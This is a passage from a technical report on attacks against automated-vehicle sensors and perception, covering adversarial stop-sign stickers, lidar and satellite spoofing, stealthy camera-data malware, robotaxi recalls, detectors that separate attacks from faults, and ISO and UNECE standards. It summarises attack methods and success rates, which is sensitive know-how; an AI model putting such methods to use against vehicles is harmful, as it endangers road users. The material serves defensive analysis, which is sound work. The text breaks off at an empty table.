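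The researchers printed patterns from the three attacks and tested them outdoors on the networks they were designed to fool. They then applied the formula at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The table shows the results for hiding a stop sign.

| Attack | Average success rate over frames | Estimated success rate against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
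| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where the car would probably detect and remember it. Accounting for this memory could also change which type of attack appeared more effective. The SIB method hid signs in about three times as many frames as it created false ones, but with memory included, its estimated success rate was 45.1 per cent for hiding a sign and 87.6 per cent for creating a false one.

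However, memory does not explain the differences between the four cars. The only car that any attack fooled had memory, and the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable function may use an older network, or that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, but they could not inspect the software.

The formula also treats the chances as independent. If an attack that works at one distance tends to work at the next, the probability of hiding the sign is higher than the product. The product is smaller when a car approaches slowly, because the car has more chances to detect the sign. If memorising a sign takes one second and the car can first detect it at 30 metres, there are about 13 chances at 5 mph but fewer than 3 at 25 mph. An attack with a 90 per cent success rate at each chance would hide the sign about 24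 per cent of the time at 5 mph and 75 per cent at 25 mph. By the study's formula, the car-park tests may have understated the danger at normal speeds, unless faster driving weakens the stickers in some other way.

The tests measured what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car braked, so they show that a published attack can disable a driver-assistance function in a moving production car, but not that it can cause a crash. The lidar evidence doesn't show that an attack can cause a crash either, because a person was driving when Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a lidar at 60 km/h.

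The same memory would also affect accidental errors. A car that misses a muddy stop sign in most frames needs to recognise it only briefly to remember it, but a car that mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign may keep the error until it has driven past.

### Has anyone interfered with sensors on the road?

A limited search of news reports up to December 2026 found no documented case of someone maliciously interfering with the sensors of a commercial automated vehicle in service. The search did not cover satellite jamming or lasers separately, so it may have missed some cases.

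Reports of "hacked" vehicles often describe research. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack in which researchers in Munich put a particular kind of tape over a lidar or camera. The attacker has to touch the vehicle, but the sensors are on the outside and passengers rarely check them.

Other hostile acts don't interfere with the sensors. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire* (Barmann, 2026) mentions a case of vandalism that left a passenger in a Waymo robotaxi helpless and in danger. *拦车抢劫还能这么干* (智行汽车, 2026), an article from a Chinese motoring outlet, relays a rider's online account of a robbery in San Francisco in which the robbers blocked a Waymo, smashed its front windows and punched the passenger. According to the article, the car stayed where it was because it treated the robbers as ordinary pedestrians.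 If the account is accurate, the car detected them correctly and they exploited its cautious driving. A robotaxi's sensors would also be measuring correctly if someone stopped it by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody has interfered with a vehicle's sensors, because an attack has to be noticed, investigated and published before it becomes a documented case. Attacks that use light or radio waves leave no mark on the road. If a vehicle brakes for a phantom object and then drives on, the event may never be investigated, and an engineer who finds a missed detection may look only for a software defect. Even if someone does suspect an attack, the recorded data may not reveal it.

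If $n$ attacks have occurred and each independently has a probability $q$ of being documented, the probability that none is documented is $(1-q)^n$. With invented values of 20 attacks and a 2 per cent chance for each, that probability is about 67 per cent. An absence of reports could therefore mean that several attacks went undocumented or that nobody has tried.

### Documented accidental failures

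Accidental perception failures do appear in official records. When a company recalls automated vehicles in the United States, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. The fix is usually a software update.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described the clearest missed detection in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter hit a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that at speeds below 0.5 metres per second, its software might not detect a person lying in certain places right next to the vehicle. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

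Even here, the stated cause only describes the failure. It doesn't show whether the sensors had a blind spot, the detector failed to recognise a person lying down, or the tracker dropped someone it had already detected.

A second Zoox filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes an empty robotaxi that drove into heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. The defect was that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This suggests a performance limitation, but Zoox left the cause field blank. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox knew of no other such event.

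NHTSA also investigated needless hard braking by Zoox vehicles. It counted four collisions involving vulnerable road users, and people were hurt in three of them. In a March 2025 recall, Zoox said its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". The attack that exploits trajectory prediction has the same effect, but it is unclear from Zoox's statement whether the vehicle misperceived an object or mispredicted the path of a real one.

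### Recalls that only look like perception failures

A vehicle can detect a hazard correctly and still decide badly how to respond. In May 2026, for example, Waymo recalled 3,791 automated driving systems because its vehicles might drive onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the vehicle "may slow but not stop in response to detecting" a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross.

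Waymo's recall over school buses is less clear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a September 2025 event in which a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Slowing down suggests that the vehicle detected the bus, but it may have misread the stop arm.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because vehicles could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Just Auto's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction zones issue* quotes the company's explanation that the software might wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards, fail to recognise the zone, or both. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) mentions only the failure to recognise construction zones, so a reader relying on it would count every case as a perception failure.

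Waymo filed two more recalls in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered 4,488 vehicles. Robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Neither description establishes whether the vehicle failed to perceive the closure or signal, or perceived it and chose the wrong action.

*Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (The Star, 2026) reports that the head of NHTSA wrote to companies in 2026 about robotaxis that had driven into active emergency scenes multiple times. These incidents could involve bad decisions as well as missed hazards.

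### What incident files leave out

A recall usually covers every vehicle that runs the affected software, so the number of vehicles recalled is not the number of failures. Zoox, for example, recalled 105 vehicles after a single event in smoke. Calculating a failure rate would require the distance those vehicles had driven, and preferably how often they had encountered heavy smoke or closed lanes. Without such figures, we cannot tell from the recalls whether Waymo's vehicles fail more often than Zoox's, or whether perception is improving.

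Recalls also capture software defects shared by a whole fleet better than faults in a single vehicle, because an operator can clean a robotaxi's dirty lens or repair its loose cable without a recall. Crash reports have gaps too. One of the four collisions in NHTSA's investigation of Zoox was not reportable under the federal crash-reporting order.

An attack could appear in these files as an accidental fault. If someone shone a light at a robotaxi and it missed a pedestrian, the company might improve the detector and report a software defect without learning about the light. The recall form has a space for the cause, which companies sometimes leave blank, but none for whether anyone checked for outside interference. Zoox's reports on the fallen rider and the smoke don't mention such a check. Both incidents have plausible accidental explanations, so the company had little reason to look for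 an attacker.

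## Can a vehicle tell an attack from a malfunction?

A vehicle that could recognise attacks would provide some of the information missing from these incident files. Its software would have to detect that some data are wrong (detection), identify the sensor that produced them (isolation), and determine whether someone caused the error (attribution). Most published detectors do not perform attribution.

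*Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is hard to trace a symptom in the sensor data to its source. The data alone usually can't identify the source, because several sources can produce the same symptom. Possible sources include broken vehicle components, surroundings that a healthy sensor can't handle, cyber-attacks, and faulty or badly designed sensors. If the vehicle's reported position jumps five metres sideways, the cause could be a damaged receiver, an echo from a building or a spoofer. Knowing that tall buildings line the road would make an echo more likely, but the vehicle would have to get that information from something other than the receiver.

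Lists of known faults can also narrow down the cause of a symptom. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links accidental camera, lidar and radar faults to their mechanisms and visible symptoms. A match suggests an accidental fault but doesn't rule out an attack with the same symptom.

### What evidence does a vehicle have?

Disagreement between sensors is often the simplest sign of an error. If the satellite receiver gives the vehicle's speed as 20 metres per second and the wheel sensors give 15, at least one is wrong. A third measurement can show which, unless the same cause has affected two of them. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that adding sensors helps against random attacks but not against an attacker who knows the sensor and targets that type.

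A single sensor's readings can also imply something physically impossible, such as a car moving ten metres sideways in a tenth of a second. Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used a model of a small test car's motion to choose which measurements to monitor. They recorded the car driving normally and with a laser blinding its depth camera, then trained software to separate normal from abnormal behaviour. All the abnormal recordings came from the laser attack, so the software had no examples of accidental blinding, such as by low sun, from which to learn the difference.

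Hardware self-tests are better at isolating faults because they monitor particular parts, such as a lidar's motor or its temperature. A failed test points to a broken part, although Jin and colleagues showed that radio interference can falsify these readings too. If a lidar reports a phantom object but passes its self-tests, the cause is more likely to be outside the lidar, though it could be a mirror rather than an attack.

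Data from other vehicles can help distinguish a broken part from outside interference. The lidar comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues relies on attacks reaching only one vehicle at a time. With satellite positioning, the reasoning is reversed, because a defect in one receiver can't explain why many in the same area go wrong together. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) describes how the false positions that ships and aircraft broadcast reveal widespread jamming and spoofing near conflict zones. This interference is deliberate, but the civilian receivers there are probably not its intended targets.

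### Allowing for brief faults

A detector that treats every disagreement between sensors as an attack will raise a false alarm whenever a wheel slips or a car enters a tunnel. Park, Ivanov and colleagues dealt with this in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (2015) by giving each sensor an allowance for brief faults.

Their method applies to sensors that measure the same quantity, such as speed. Sensor $i$ reports a value $y_i$, and the true value should lie between $y_i - \varepsilon_i$ and $y_i + \varepsilon_i$. The sensor may break this rule at most $e_i$ times in any $w_i$ consecutive measurements. Two sensors disagree when their intervals don't overlap:

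$$|y_i - y_j| > \varepsilon_i + \varepsilon_j.$$

At least one of them must then be wrong, but the fault may be brief. The method therefore counts the disagreements over the shorter of the two sensors' windows and raises an alarm only when

$$N_{ij} > e_i + e_j,$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the count. So many disagreements cannot occur unless at least one sensor has exceeded its allowance.

To isolate the bad sensor, the method needs a limit on how many sensors an attacker can control. If that limit is $a$, any sensor that has triggered alarms with more than $a$ others must be bad, because otherwise all of those others would be bad, which would exceed the limit. With three sensors and at most one under attack, the bad sensor is the one that triggers alarms with both others.

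Park and colleagues tested the method on an unmanned ground vehicle that measured its speed with a wheel sensor on each side and a GPS receiver. They set the allowances from four minutes of driving at 1 metre per second on grass, asphalt and snow, where the wheels sometimes slipped. For a window of 50 measurements, or 5 seconds, the left wheel sensor had an error bound of 0.195 metres per second and an allowance of 11 faults. The GPS had a bound of 0.19 metres per second and an allowance of 9 faults. These two sensors therefore disagreed when their readings differed by more than 0.385 metres per second, and the 21st disagreement within 5 seconds set off the alarm.

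The researchers then added false speeds to one sensor's data in recordings of 17 drives. The table shows the percentage of checks in which the detector raised an alarm. The false speed was too high by either a constant 0.8 metres per second or a random amount up to 0.8. In the last column, the attacker sees the other sensors' readings and chooses values that make the combined estimate as uncertain as possible.

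| Detector | False alarms without an attack | Constant error | Random error | Attacker who sees the other readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with no allowance | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 1-second window | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| 5-second window | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 20-second window | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The earlier method detected fewer attacks partly because it needed wider intervals to avoid treating ordinary faults as attacks. Longer windows improved detection and added little time, but none of the detectors worked against an attacker who could see the other readings.

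The method relies on attacks lasting longer than brief faults. An attack that stays within the allowance looks exactly like brief faults, and Park and colleagues left such attacks for future work. The allowance can also be large. If both wheel sensors are working perfectly, the GPS speed can be wrong by any amount in 20 of every 50 measurements, more than twice the GPS's own allowance, without setting off the alarm. If two sensors' allowances add up to the whole window, no disagreement between them can trigger the alarm.

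The method also doesn't distinguish attacks from permanent faults. The paper defines any sensor that exceeds its allowance as "attacked", including one with a damaged part. The alarm means that an error has lasted too long to be an ordinary brief fault, so someone still has to find the cause.

### Checking the perception output against the camera

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the perception output fits the camera's view from one frame to the next. The program picks out small, distinctive details in each image, such as corners and edges, and calculates their 3D positions from successive frames. It then predicts where the details should appear in the next image and measures the error.

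The error grows when spoofed data indicate that the vehicle is sliding sideways but the surroundings don't shift in the image to match. In one simulated test it reached 132, above the alarm threshold of 40. The program detects a phantom obstacle by checking whether the details inside the obstacle's box are at the reported distance. It detects a hidden car by checking whether the car's box has vanished while the details on the car are still where they should be.

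In simulation, PhyScout detected examples of all five types of inconsistency the researchers defined. Detection took 55 to 75 milliseconds, less than the 208 milliseconds Apollo took to turn false data into a driving command. On a small indoor vehicle moving at 1 metre per second, PhyScout flagged every stop sign with an adversarial pattern in about 80 milliseconds and never flagged an ordinary one. The paper gives the number of trials as 20 in one place and 10 in another. Even 20 trials without a false alarm would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14 per cent per trial.

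These results are weak evidence about whether a vehicle can tell attacks from accidental faults. The simulated attacks altered Apollo's internal data directly, so a software fault that made the same changes would have triggered the same alarms. Even an ordinary missed detection counts as an attack under the rule for hidden cars. The harmless cases were normal driving and ordinary signs, with no dirty lenses or faulty sensors. Xu and colleagues also exclude very dim light and heavy fog, and acknowledge that relying on the camera alone creates a single point of failure.

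The simulated position attack was abrupt, moving the vehicle's reported position by 0.2 in the simulator's coordinates at every frame. Two other detectors look for more gradual satellite spoofing. The detector in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) responded three and four measurements after the two attacks in a continuous recording began. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) compares a similar detector with a simpler one that uses a Kalman filter. Both caught the two attacks in the test recording, but the simpler detector had a shorter average delay and no false alarms. The more complex detectors in both papers raised alarms during normal operation. Two attacks are too few to rank the methods.

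### An attack that stays within normal errors

Detectors like these look for data that differ from normal. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack whose changes stay within the ordinary errors of Apollo's camera-based object detector. The attacker knows Apollo's code and can alter the camera images on their way to the computer. Small changes make another road user seem to move sideways or disappear, and a neural network sets the attack's start time and duration.

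The researchers first measured the detector's errors during ten minutes of simulated driving without an attack. They then limited each false shift in position to one standard deviation of the usual error, and kept the length of each disappearance within the range that covers 99 per cent of the detector's ordinary lapses.

In simulation, the attack caused what the paper calls an accident in 52.6 per cent of 568 runs, and emergency braking in 75.2 per cent of 851. Attacks on random road users at random times caused no accidents and made the vehicle brake hard in only 2.3 per cent of 131 runs. But those random attacks took place in different traffic. The comparison in the table is fairer because the scene and target are the same and only the timing and duration are random.

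| False change | Accidents with chosen timing | Accidents with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian disappears | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Pedestrian seems to leave the vehicle's path | 84.1% | 3.5% |
| Car ahead disappears | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Car ahead seems to leave the lane | 17.3% | 2.8% |

Jha and colleagues counted an accident whenever the safety margin fell below 4 metres, because the simulator halted when objects came closer than that. Some of these accidents might therefore not have been collisions. Hiding a pedestrian typically took only 14 altered frames, or about a second. The lidar didn't make up for the camera's error because its software often failed to register distant pedestrians.

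The paper argues that a defender would mistake the changes for noise, but it doesn't report a test against a working attack detector. A detector that checked the order of the errors might be able to tell the difference. Moving a pedestrian's apparent path to the left requires most of the false shifts to point left. If ordinary errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, four in a row would point left one time in 16, and 20 in a row about one time in a million. The attack needed roughly 4 to 20 frames to shift an object, so this check could expose the longer sequences. However, real errors often persist from frame to frame, which would make a long run less suspicious.

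The limit on disappearances also rests on a loose definition of a miss. The researchers counted an object as missed when the detector's box overlapped its true position by less than 60 per cent, so many of the "lapses" may have been badly placed boxes, whereas the attack made objects disappear altogether. Even so, an alarm set to flag every lapse of this length would also flag many accidental ones.

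An attack that alters data after measurement can leave a different kind of evidence. Marazzi, Longari and colleagues propose adding a hidden watermark to lidar data so that the receiver can detect later changes. *Threat Discrimination Between Attacks and Faults for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a changing watermark to separate attacks from physical faults. In principle, wrong data from a faulty sensor still carry an intact watermark, while altering data in transit damages the watermark. Like a digital signature, a watermark can't expose data that were already false when measured, as in attacks that use a laser or a sticker.

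### Why most suspicious patterns would be accidents

Suppose engineers find a pattern that appears in 90 per cent of attacks but only 1 per cent of brief accidental faults. It seems to be strong evidence of an attack, but its value also depends on how common attacks are. As an illustration with invented rates, let a vehicle have 0.01 brief faults and 0.000001 attacks per hour. When the pattern appears, the probability of an attack is

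$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.9}{0.000001 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009,$$

or about 0.9 per cent. In a million hours of driving, the pattern would appear in about 100 accidental faults and probably in the one attack.

If a second, independent pattern with the same rates also appeared, the probability would rise to about 45 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve, however. A long gap in the lidar data usually causes a long gap in the object list, so the two are not independent evidence.

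The probability of an attack depends as much on the local rate of attacks as on the pattern. If attacks happened once in 1,000 hours, the original pattern alone would indicate an attack with a probability of 90 per cent. A detector tuned for a conflict zone could therefore be nearly useless for attribution in an ordinary city. Nobody knows the real rate of attacks on vehicle sensors, so a reported "90 per cent probability of attack" depends on an assumed rate. Attackers who learn which pattern the detector uses can also try to avoid it, which would lower the 90 per cent in the example.

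### When does the cause matter?

A vehicle can slow down when its lidar data seem unreliable, whether the cause is an attack or a malfunction. Other responses depend more on the cause.

| Response | If the cause is accidental | If the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and leave more room | Usually reduces the danger | Usually reduces the danger, but may be what the attacker wants |
| Restart the sensor | May clear a software fault | Removes the sensor for a while, and the false signal may still be there afterwards |
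| Switch to an identical backup | Works if only one unit is broken | May fail because the backup has the same weakness |
| Warn other vehicles | Useful for fog or a shared software defect, but not for one loose cable | Useful if the attacker may target others |
| Save the raw sensor data | Helps engineers find the defect | May preserve the only evidence |

Slowing down is usually a suitable response to either an attack or a malfunction, but not always. An attacker who creates phantom objects may want the vehicle to brake in front of a lorry or stop in a dangerous place. A vehicle that always stops when its sensors disagree also gives an attacker an easy way to disable it.

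The vehicle can take precautions without being sure of an attack. At the 0.9 per cent probability in the example, there are about 110 accidental faults for each attack. A precaution against attacks is then worth taking if the harm it prevents in an attack is more than about 110 times the harm it does in a false alarm. Saving a minute of raw data does little harm and could easily meet that condition. Stopping a whole fleet for the same alarm probably would not, although several alarms from different vehicles at one junction would be much stronger evidence of an attack.

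People may have to make some of these decisions. The University of Michigan's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a project that began in 2025, aims to help operators of vehicles in contested areas detect, diagnose and respond to attacks as they happen. It includes work on how to show operators the threat, the vehicle's state and the available countermeasures.

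### Looking for the cause after a crash

Investigators have more time than the vehicle does, and they can examine the sensor and use evidence from outside the vehicle. If a lidar still loses the same points in the workshop, a permanent fault is the likely cause. If it works normally, they can't conclude that someone attacked it, because brief faults and remote attacks can both leave a sensor undamaged.

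*ROCAS* (2024) presents a method for finding the causes of automated driving accidents. It looks for incorrect settings in the driving software, which can cause a crash even when the code has no bug. The paper describes the search for root causes in these systems as little studied. An investigator who looks only for incorrect settings would miss an attack made with a laser.

A method developed for electricity networks uses more kinds of evidence. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that physical measurements alone don't separate faults from attacks accurately enough. They also warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond badly and leave the system more vulnerable.

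Their program starts with the measurement identified in an incident report. It traces where the software got that value and which commands it influenced, then compares the logged events with patterns typical of each cause. The researchers tried it in five case studies and used one to explore when the method would identify the wrong cause.

The same approach could help if an attacker had installed malware on a vehicle or altered messages between its computers. It would help less with false laser echoes, because the software handles them like any other lidar points. Hallyburton and Pajic's emergency stop shows that even interference inside a sensor can look like an ordinary fault from the outside.

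Evidence of how an error arose is more useful than the error itself. A car missing from the object list could have dozens of causes, but there are very few explanations for a pattern printed on a road sign or malicious code in the camera system. For a jammed lidar, the best evidence may be the full waveform that Yoshida and colleagues used. Lidars normally discard the waveform, so a vehicle would have to save it as soon as the data looked suspicious, long before anyone knew whether the cause mattered.

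## Why are malicious and accidental faults usually tested separately?

Years before any crash, a vehicle's developers have to consider why it might fail to detect a pedestrian, so that they can decide which engineers will test for what. Three international standards divide that work according to whether something in the vehicle breaks, works as designed but performs badly, or is attacked.

### One missed pedestrian under three standards

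ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the volume that defines the terms used in ISO 26262, limits the series to hazards from the "malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. Random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part, and systematic failures, such as a software bug, can both cause this behaviour.

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, applies when nothing has broken. It covers what ISO calls functional insufficiencies, meaning that the specification leaves something out or the system performs too poorly under some conditions. Attacks come under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which ISO wrote with SAE International, an association of engineers. It defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions that carry out a threat.

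Suppose a car's lidar misses a pedestrian on a crossing because part of its receiver has failed. Under ISO 26262, engineers assess how dangerous that failure is, set a safety goal for the whole vehicle, and add measures to prevent or control the failure, such as a self-test.

If the receiver works but low sun drowns out the pedestrian's echo, the case falls under ISO 21448 instead. In that standard's terms, the sun is a "triggering condition" and the lidar's poor performance in bright light is the insufficiency. The engineers might improve the sensor, restrict when the car may drive itself, or have the car hand control to a person.

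If someone at the roadside causes the bright light with a laser, ISO/SAE 21434 applies. Engineers describe the steps an attacker would take, judge how easy those steps are, and estimate the harm. In all three cases, the planner receives the same object list with the pedestrian missing.

The table applies ISO's division of causes to more versions of the example.

| Why the car misses the pedestrian | Standards that cover the cause |
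|---|---|
| A programming mistake deletes the pedestrian from the object list | ISO 26262 |
| The detector cannot recognise a person lying down | ISO 21448 |
| Stray radio waves from a nearby transmitter disturb the lidar | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and standards on electromagnetic interference |
| Someone aims radio waves at the lidar to disturb it | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The two radio cases can involve the same physical effect in the same circuit, and they fall under different standards only because the sender's intention differs. Better shielding would help in both.

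The definitions also overlap. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a missing requirement is a "weakness", which becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it. Suppose a lidar's specification doesn't require it to reject pulses from other lasers. That omission is an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448 when a neighbouring car's lidar causes a false point, and a vulnerability under ISO/SAE 21434 when an attacker causes one. Adding the missing requirement could address both problems.

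ISO also acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different measures. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. They would therefore find no departure in a lidar that performs exactly as designed in low sun.

Testing malicious and accidental faults separately is riskiest when the two combine. The satellite-spoofing attack FusionRipper, for example, relied on ordinary errors that had already made the vehicle's position estimate uncertain. A security team that assumed good lidar data could correctly conclude that spoofing was harmless on its own, and a safety team that assumed genuine satellite signals could conclude the same about a period of poor lidar matching, yet the two together could still send the vehicle off the road.

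### Can an attack have a failure rate?

One argument for separation is that engineers can give accidents a rate but can't do the same for attacks. For any cause of a missed pedestrian, the number of misses per hour is

$$\text{miss rate} = r\,q,$$

where $r$ is how often the cause arises while a pedestrian is in front of the car, and $q$ is the probability that the car then misses the pedestrian. If low sun coincides with a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, and the car misses one such pedestrian in 100, it will miss one every 100,000 hours on average.

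Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures by running many copies of a part. If 1,000 receivers run for 1,000 hours each and two fail, the failure rate is about two per million hours. The rate of attacks depends on how many people want to, for example, hide a pedestrian from a car, and engineers can't measure that by running more receivers.

ISO/SAE therefore express cybersecurity risk in terms of impact and "attack feasibility", or how easy it is to carry out an attack successfully. Feasibility doesn't measure how often an attack will happen, because people may have no reason to attempt an easy attack, and a determined group may attempt a hard one repeatedly.

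An attack's feasibility can also change while the vehicle stays the same, as it did when researchers improved their attacks on one older lidar model. ISO/SAE warn that attack techniques may have evolved since engineers first assessed a component they now want to reuse. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current and to report to the authorities at least once a year on what their monitoring has found, including new attacks.

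However, performance limitations often lack reliable rates too. In the thermal-camera study, the conditions for one dangerous loss of contrast were about three times as common in one public image collection as in another, so an estimate of $r$ would depend on the collection used. Recall reports don't help much with $q$, because they don't include the number of times a fleet met the conditions in which it failed. ISO 21448 has a clause on estimating the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, whose causes engineers can't list.

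A software bug may produce the same error every time a particular situation occurs, so its error rate depends on how often vehicles meet that situation, not on wear. Of the accidental causes discussed here, only random hardware failures have rates that engineers can measure by running parts on a bench.

A real difference remains, which is that the sun doesn't respond to what engineers do. If a fleet drives for $T$ hours without a particular kind of failure, and failures occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about

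$$\frac{3}{T}.$$

If a fleet drove three million hours without a miss in low sun, that would suggest a miss rate of at most one per million hours, provided that the fleet keeps driving in similar places and seasons. The same record for attacks would be a poor predictor of next year's rate, because someone might publish an easier method or a conflict might give people a new motive. The record itself might also be wrong, since the fleet might have missed some attacks without anyone noticing.

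This justifies analyzing separately how often attacks and accidents are likely to occur, but not testing their effects separately, because engineers can measure $q$ without knowing $r$. For example, a test on a closed track can measure how often a car brakes for a pedestrian after losing a fifth of its lidar points, even if no one knows how often a fault or a laser will remove them.

### Taking a sample or searching for a weakness

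Safety engineers often want to know how a vehicle performs across the conditions it will meet, while security engineers want to know whether anything will defeat it. ISO/SAE define penetration testing as testing that mimics real attacks to find ways of compromising a cybersecurity goal. Finding even one such way is useful, even though it doesn't show how often it would occur.

Combining the results of the two approaches can produce a meaningless number. Suppose a safety team tests a car in 300 randomly chosen low-sun scenes, and the car misses the pedestrian in three, or 1 per cent. A security team then searches for difficult scenes, and the car misses the pedestrian in 60 of the 100 worst it finds. Combined, the results are 63 misses in 400 scenes, or about 16 per cent. That figure is neither the miss rate in ordinary low-sun driving nor the rate an attacker could achieve.

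The two approaches also differ in what a clean result means. If a random test finds no misses, testers can calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. If a penetration test finds nothing, a better team might still succeed, because the result depends on the testers' skill, the time they had and what they knew about the software.

Safety testing can also involve searching for failures. Jha and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both used search to find dangerous accidental faults. A safety engineer who tries every sun angle until the detector fails is working much like a penetration tester. ISO lists injecting potential triggering conditions, alongside long-term driving tests, as an example of verification under ISO 21448.

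Random sampling and searching for failures need different test plans and separate statistics, but testers can use both for accidental faults. Random sampling is less useful for attacks because nobody knows the distribution to sample from, although testers can still repeat a chosen attack many times to measure how reliably it works.

Under UNECE's regulation, the approval authority tests a vehicle "by sampling", either itself or together with the manufacturer. This means checking a selection of the security measures that the manufacturer has documented, with a focus on high risks. The term can mislead, because the tests provide evidence that those measures exist and work, but not an estimate of how often attacks would succeed.

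### Should the results stay secret?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Companies may show it to regulators and partners to earn their trust, but a detailed account of how to hide a pedestrian from the same vehicle could help an attacker, at least until the manufacturer fixes the weakness.

ISO/SAE 21434 requires each company to define when sharing cybersecurity information, inside and outside the company, is required, permitted or prohibited. The rules may cover redaction and how recipients must handle highly sensitive material. Security still has a counterpart to the safety case, called a cybersecurity case, which ISO/SAE define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. The two documents have the same form and mainly need different rules about who may read them.

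Regulators already handle some of this material in confidence. Under UNECE's regulation, a manufacturer must give the authority enough information to make its checks, including trade secrets, and the authority must keep that information confidential. Authorities share approvals and their assessment methods through a secure database.

Information about accidents can also help attackers. Zoox's public recall reports on the fallen rider and the smoke informed owners and regulators, but they also described weaknesses that someone could have exploited in vehicles without the update.

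Secrecy therefore justifies restricting some reports, but not analysing or testing attacks separately. A company can tell its safety engineers that interference makes a car lose track of a pedestrian for two seconds, without disclosing the signal settings that cause it. If it tells them nothing, they may design a fallback that relies on the sensor an attacker can disable.

### Different teams, different habits

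The same ISO subcommittee, which deals with electrical and electronic components in road vehicles, prepared all three standards. It worked with an SAE committee on the cybersecurity standard.

Research is more divided. Nascimento and colleagues describe a persistent gap between AI researchers and safety engineers. They criticise adversarial robustness research for isolating vulnerabilities without tracing the resulting errors through the vehicle, and fault-injection studies for often targeting a single sensor. The gap they describe only partly overlaps with the divide between security and safety. They also reviewed published research, which can't show how engineers in car companies work.

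ISO/SAE 21434 requires a company to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, such as functional safety, and to set up communication channels between them. Engineers might exchange information about hazards and threats, or compare safety goals with security goals. A project may include its cybersecurity plan in the general project plan, as long as the cybersecurity activities are still identifiable.

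One especially good reason ISO/SAE give for these channels is that cybersecurity requirements can conflict with functional safety requirements. The radio attack by Jin and colleagues, which made two lidars shut down over a false fault report, illustrates this conflict. A safety engineer would usually want a lidar with a broken motor to switch itself off, but a security engineer would ask whether someone could fake the fault report to shut the lidar down and blind the car. Each could approve the design after testing only their own case.

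One can still argue for some independence. A team that has spent years making a vehicle safe in ordinary traffic may not think like an attacker, or may not want to delay the vehicle's release over an attack that has never happened. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) recommends "an independent voice" for cybersecurity within the process of designing a safe vehicle. That calls for separate expertise and the authority to object, but it doesn't require a second test track. Separate department budgets explain why the tests are separate, but they don't justify it.

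### How regulators deal with sensor manipulation

NHTSA's guidance is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 is a condition of approval in the countries that apply it. Authorities there must refuse approval if a manufacturer has not considered the risks from every threat on the regulation's list. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to those of ISO/SAE 21434.

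Several threats on UNECE's list involve sensors or false signals. The table shows them with the mitigations that the regulation links to them.

| Threat | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|
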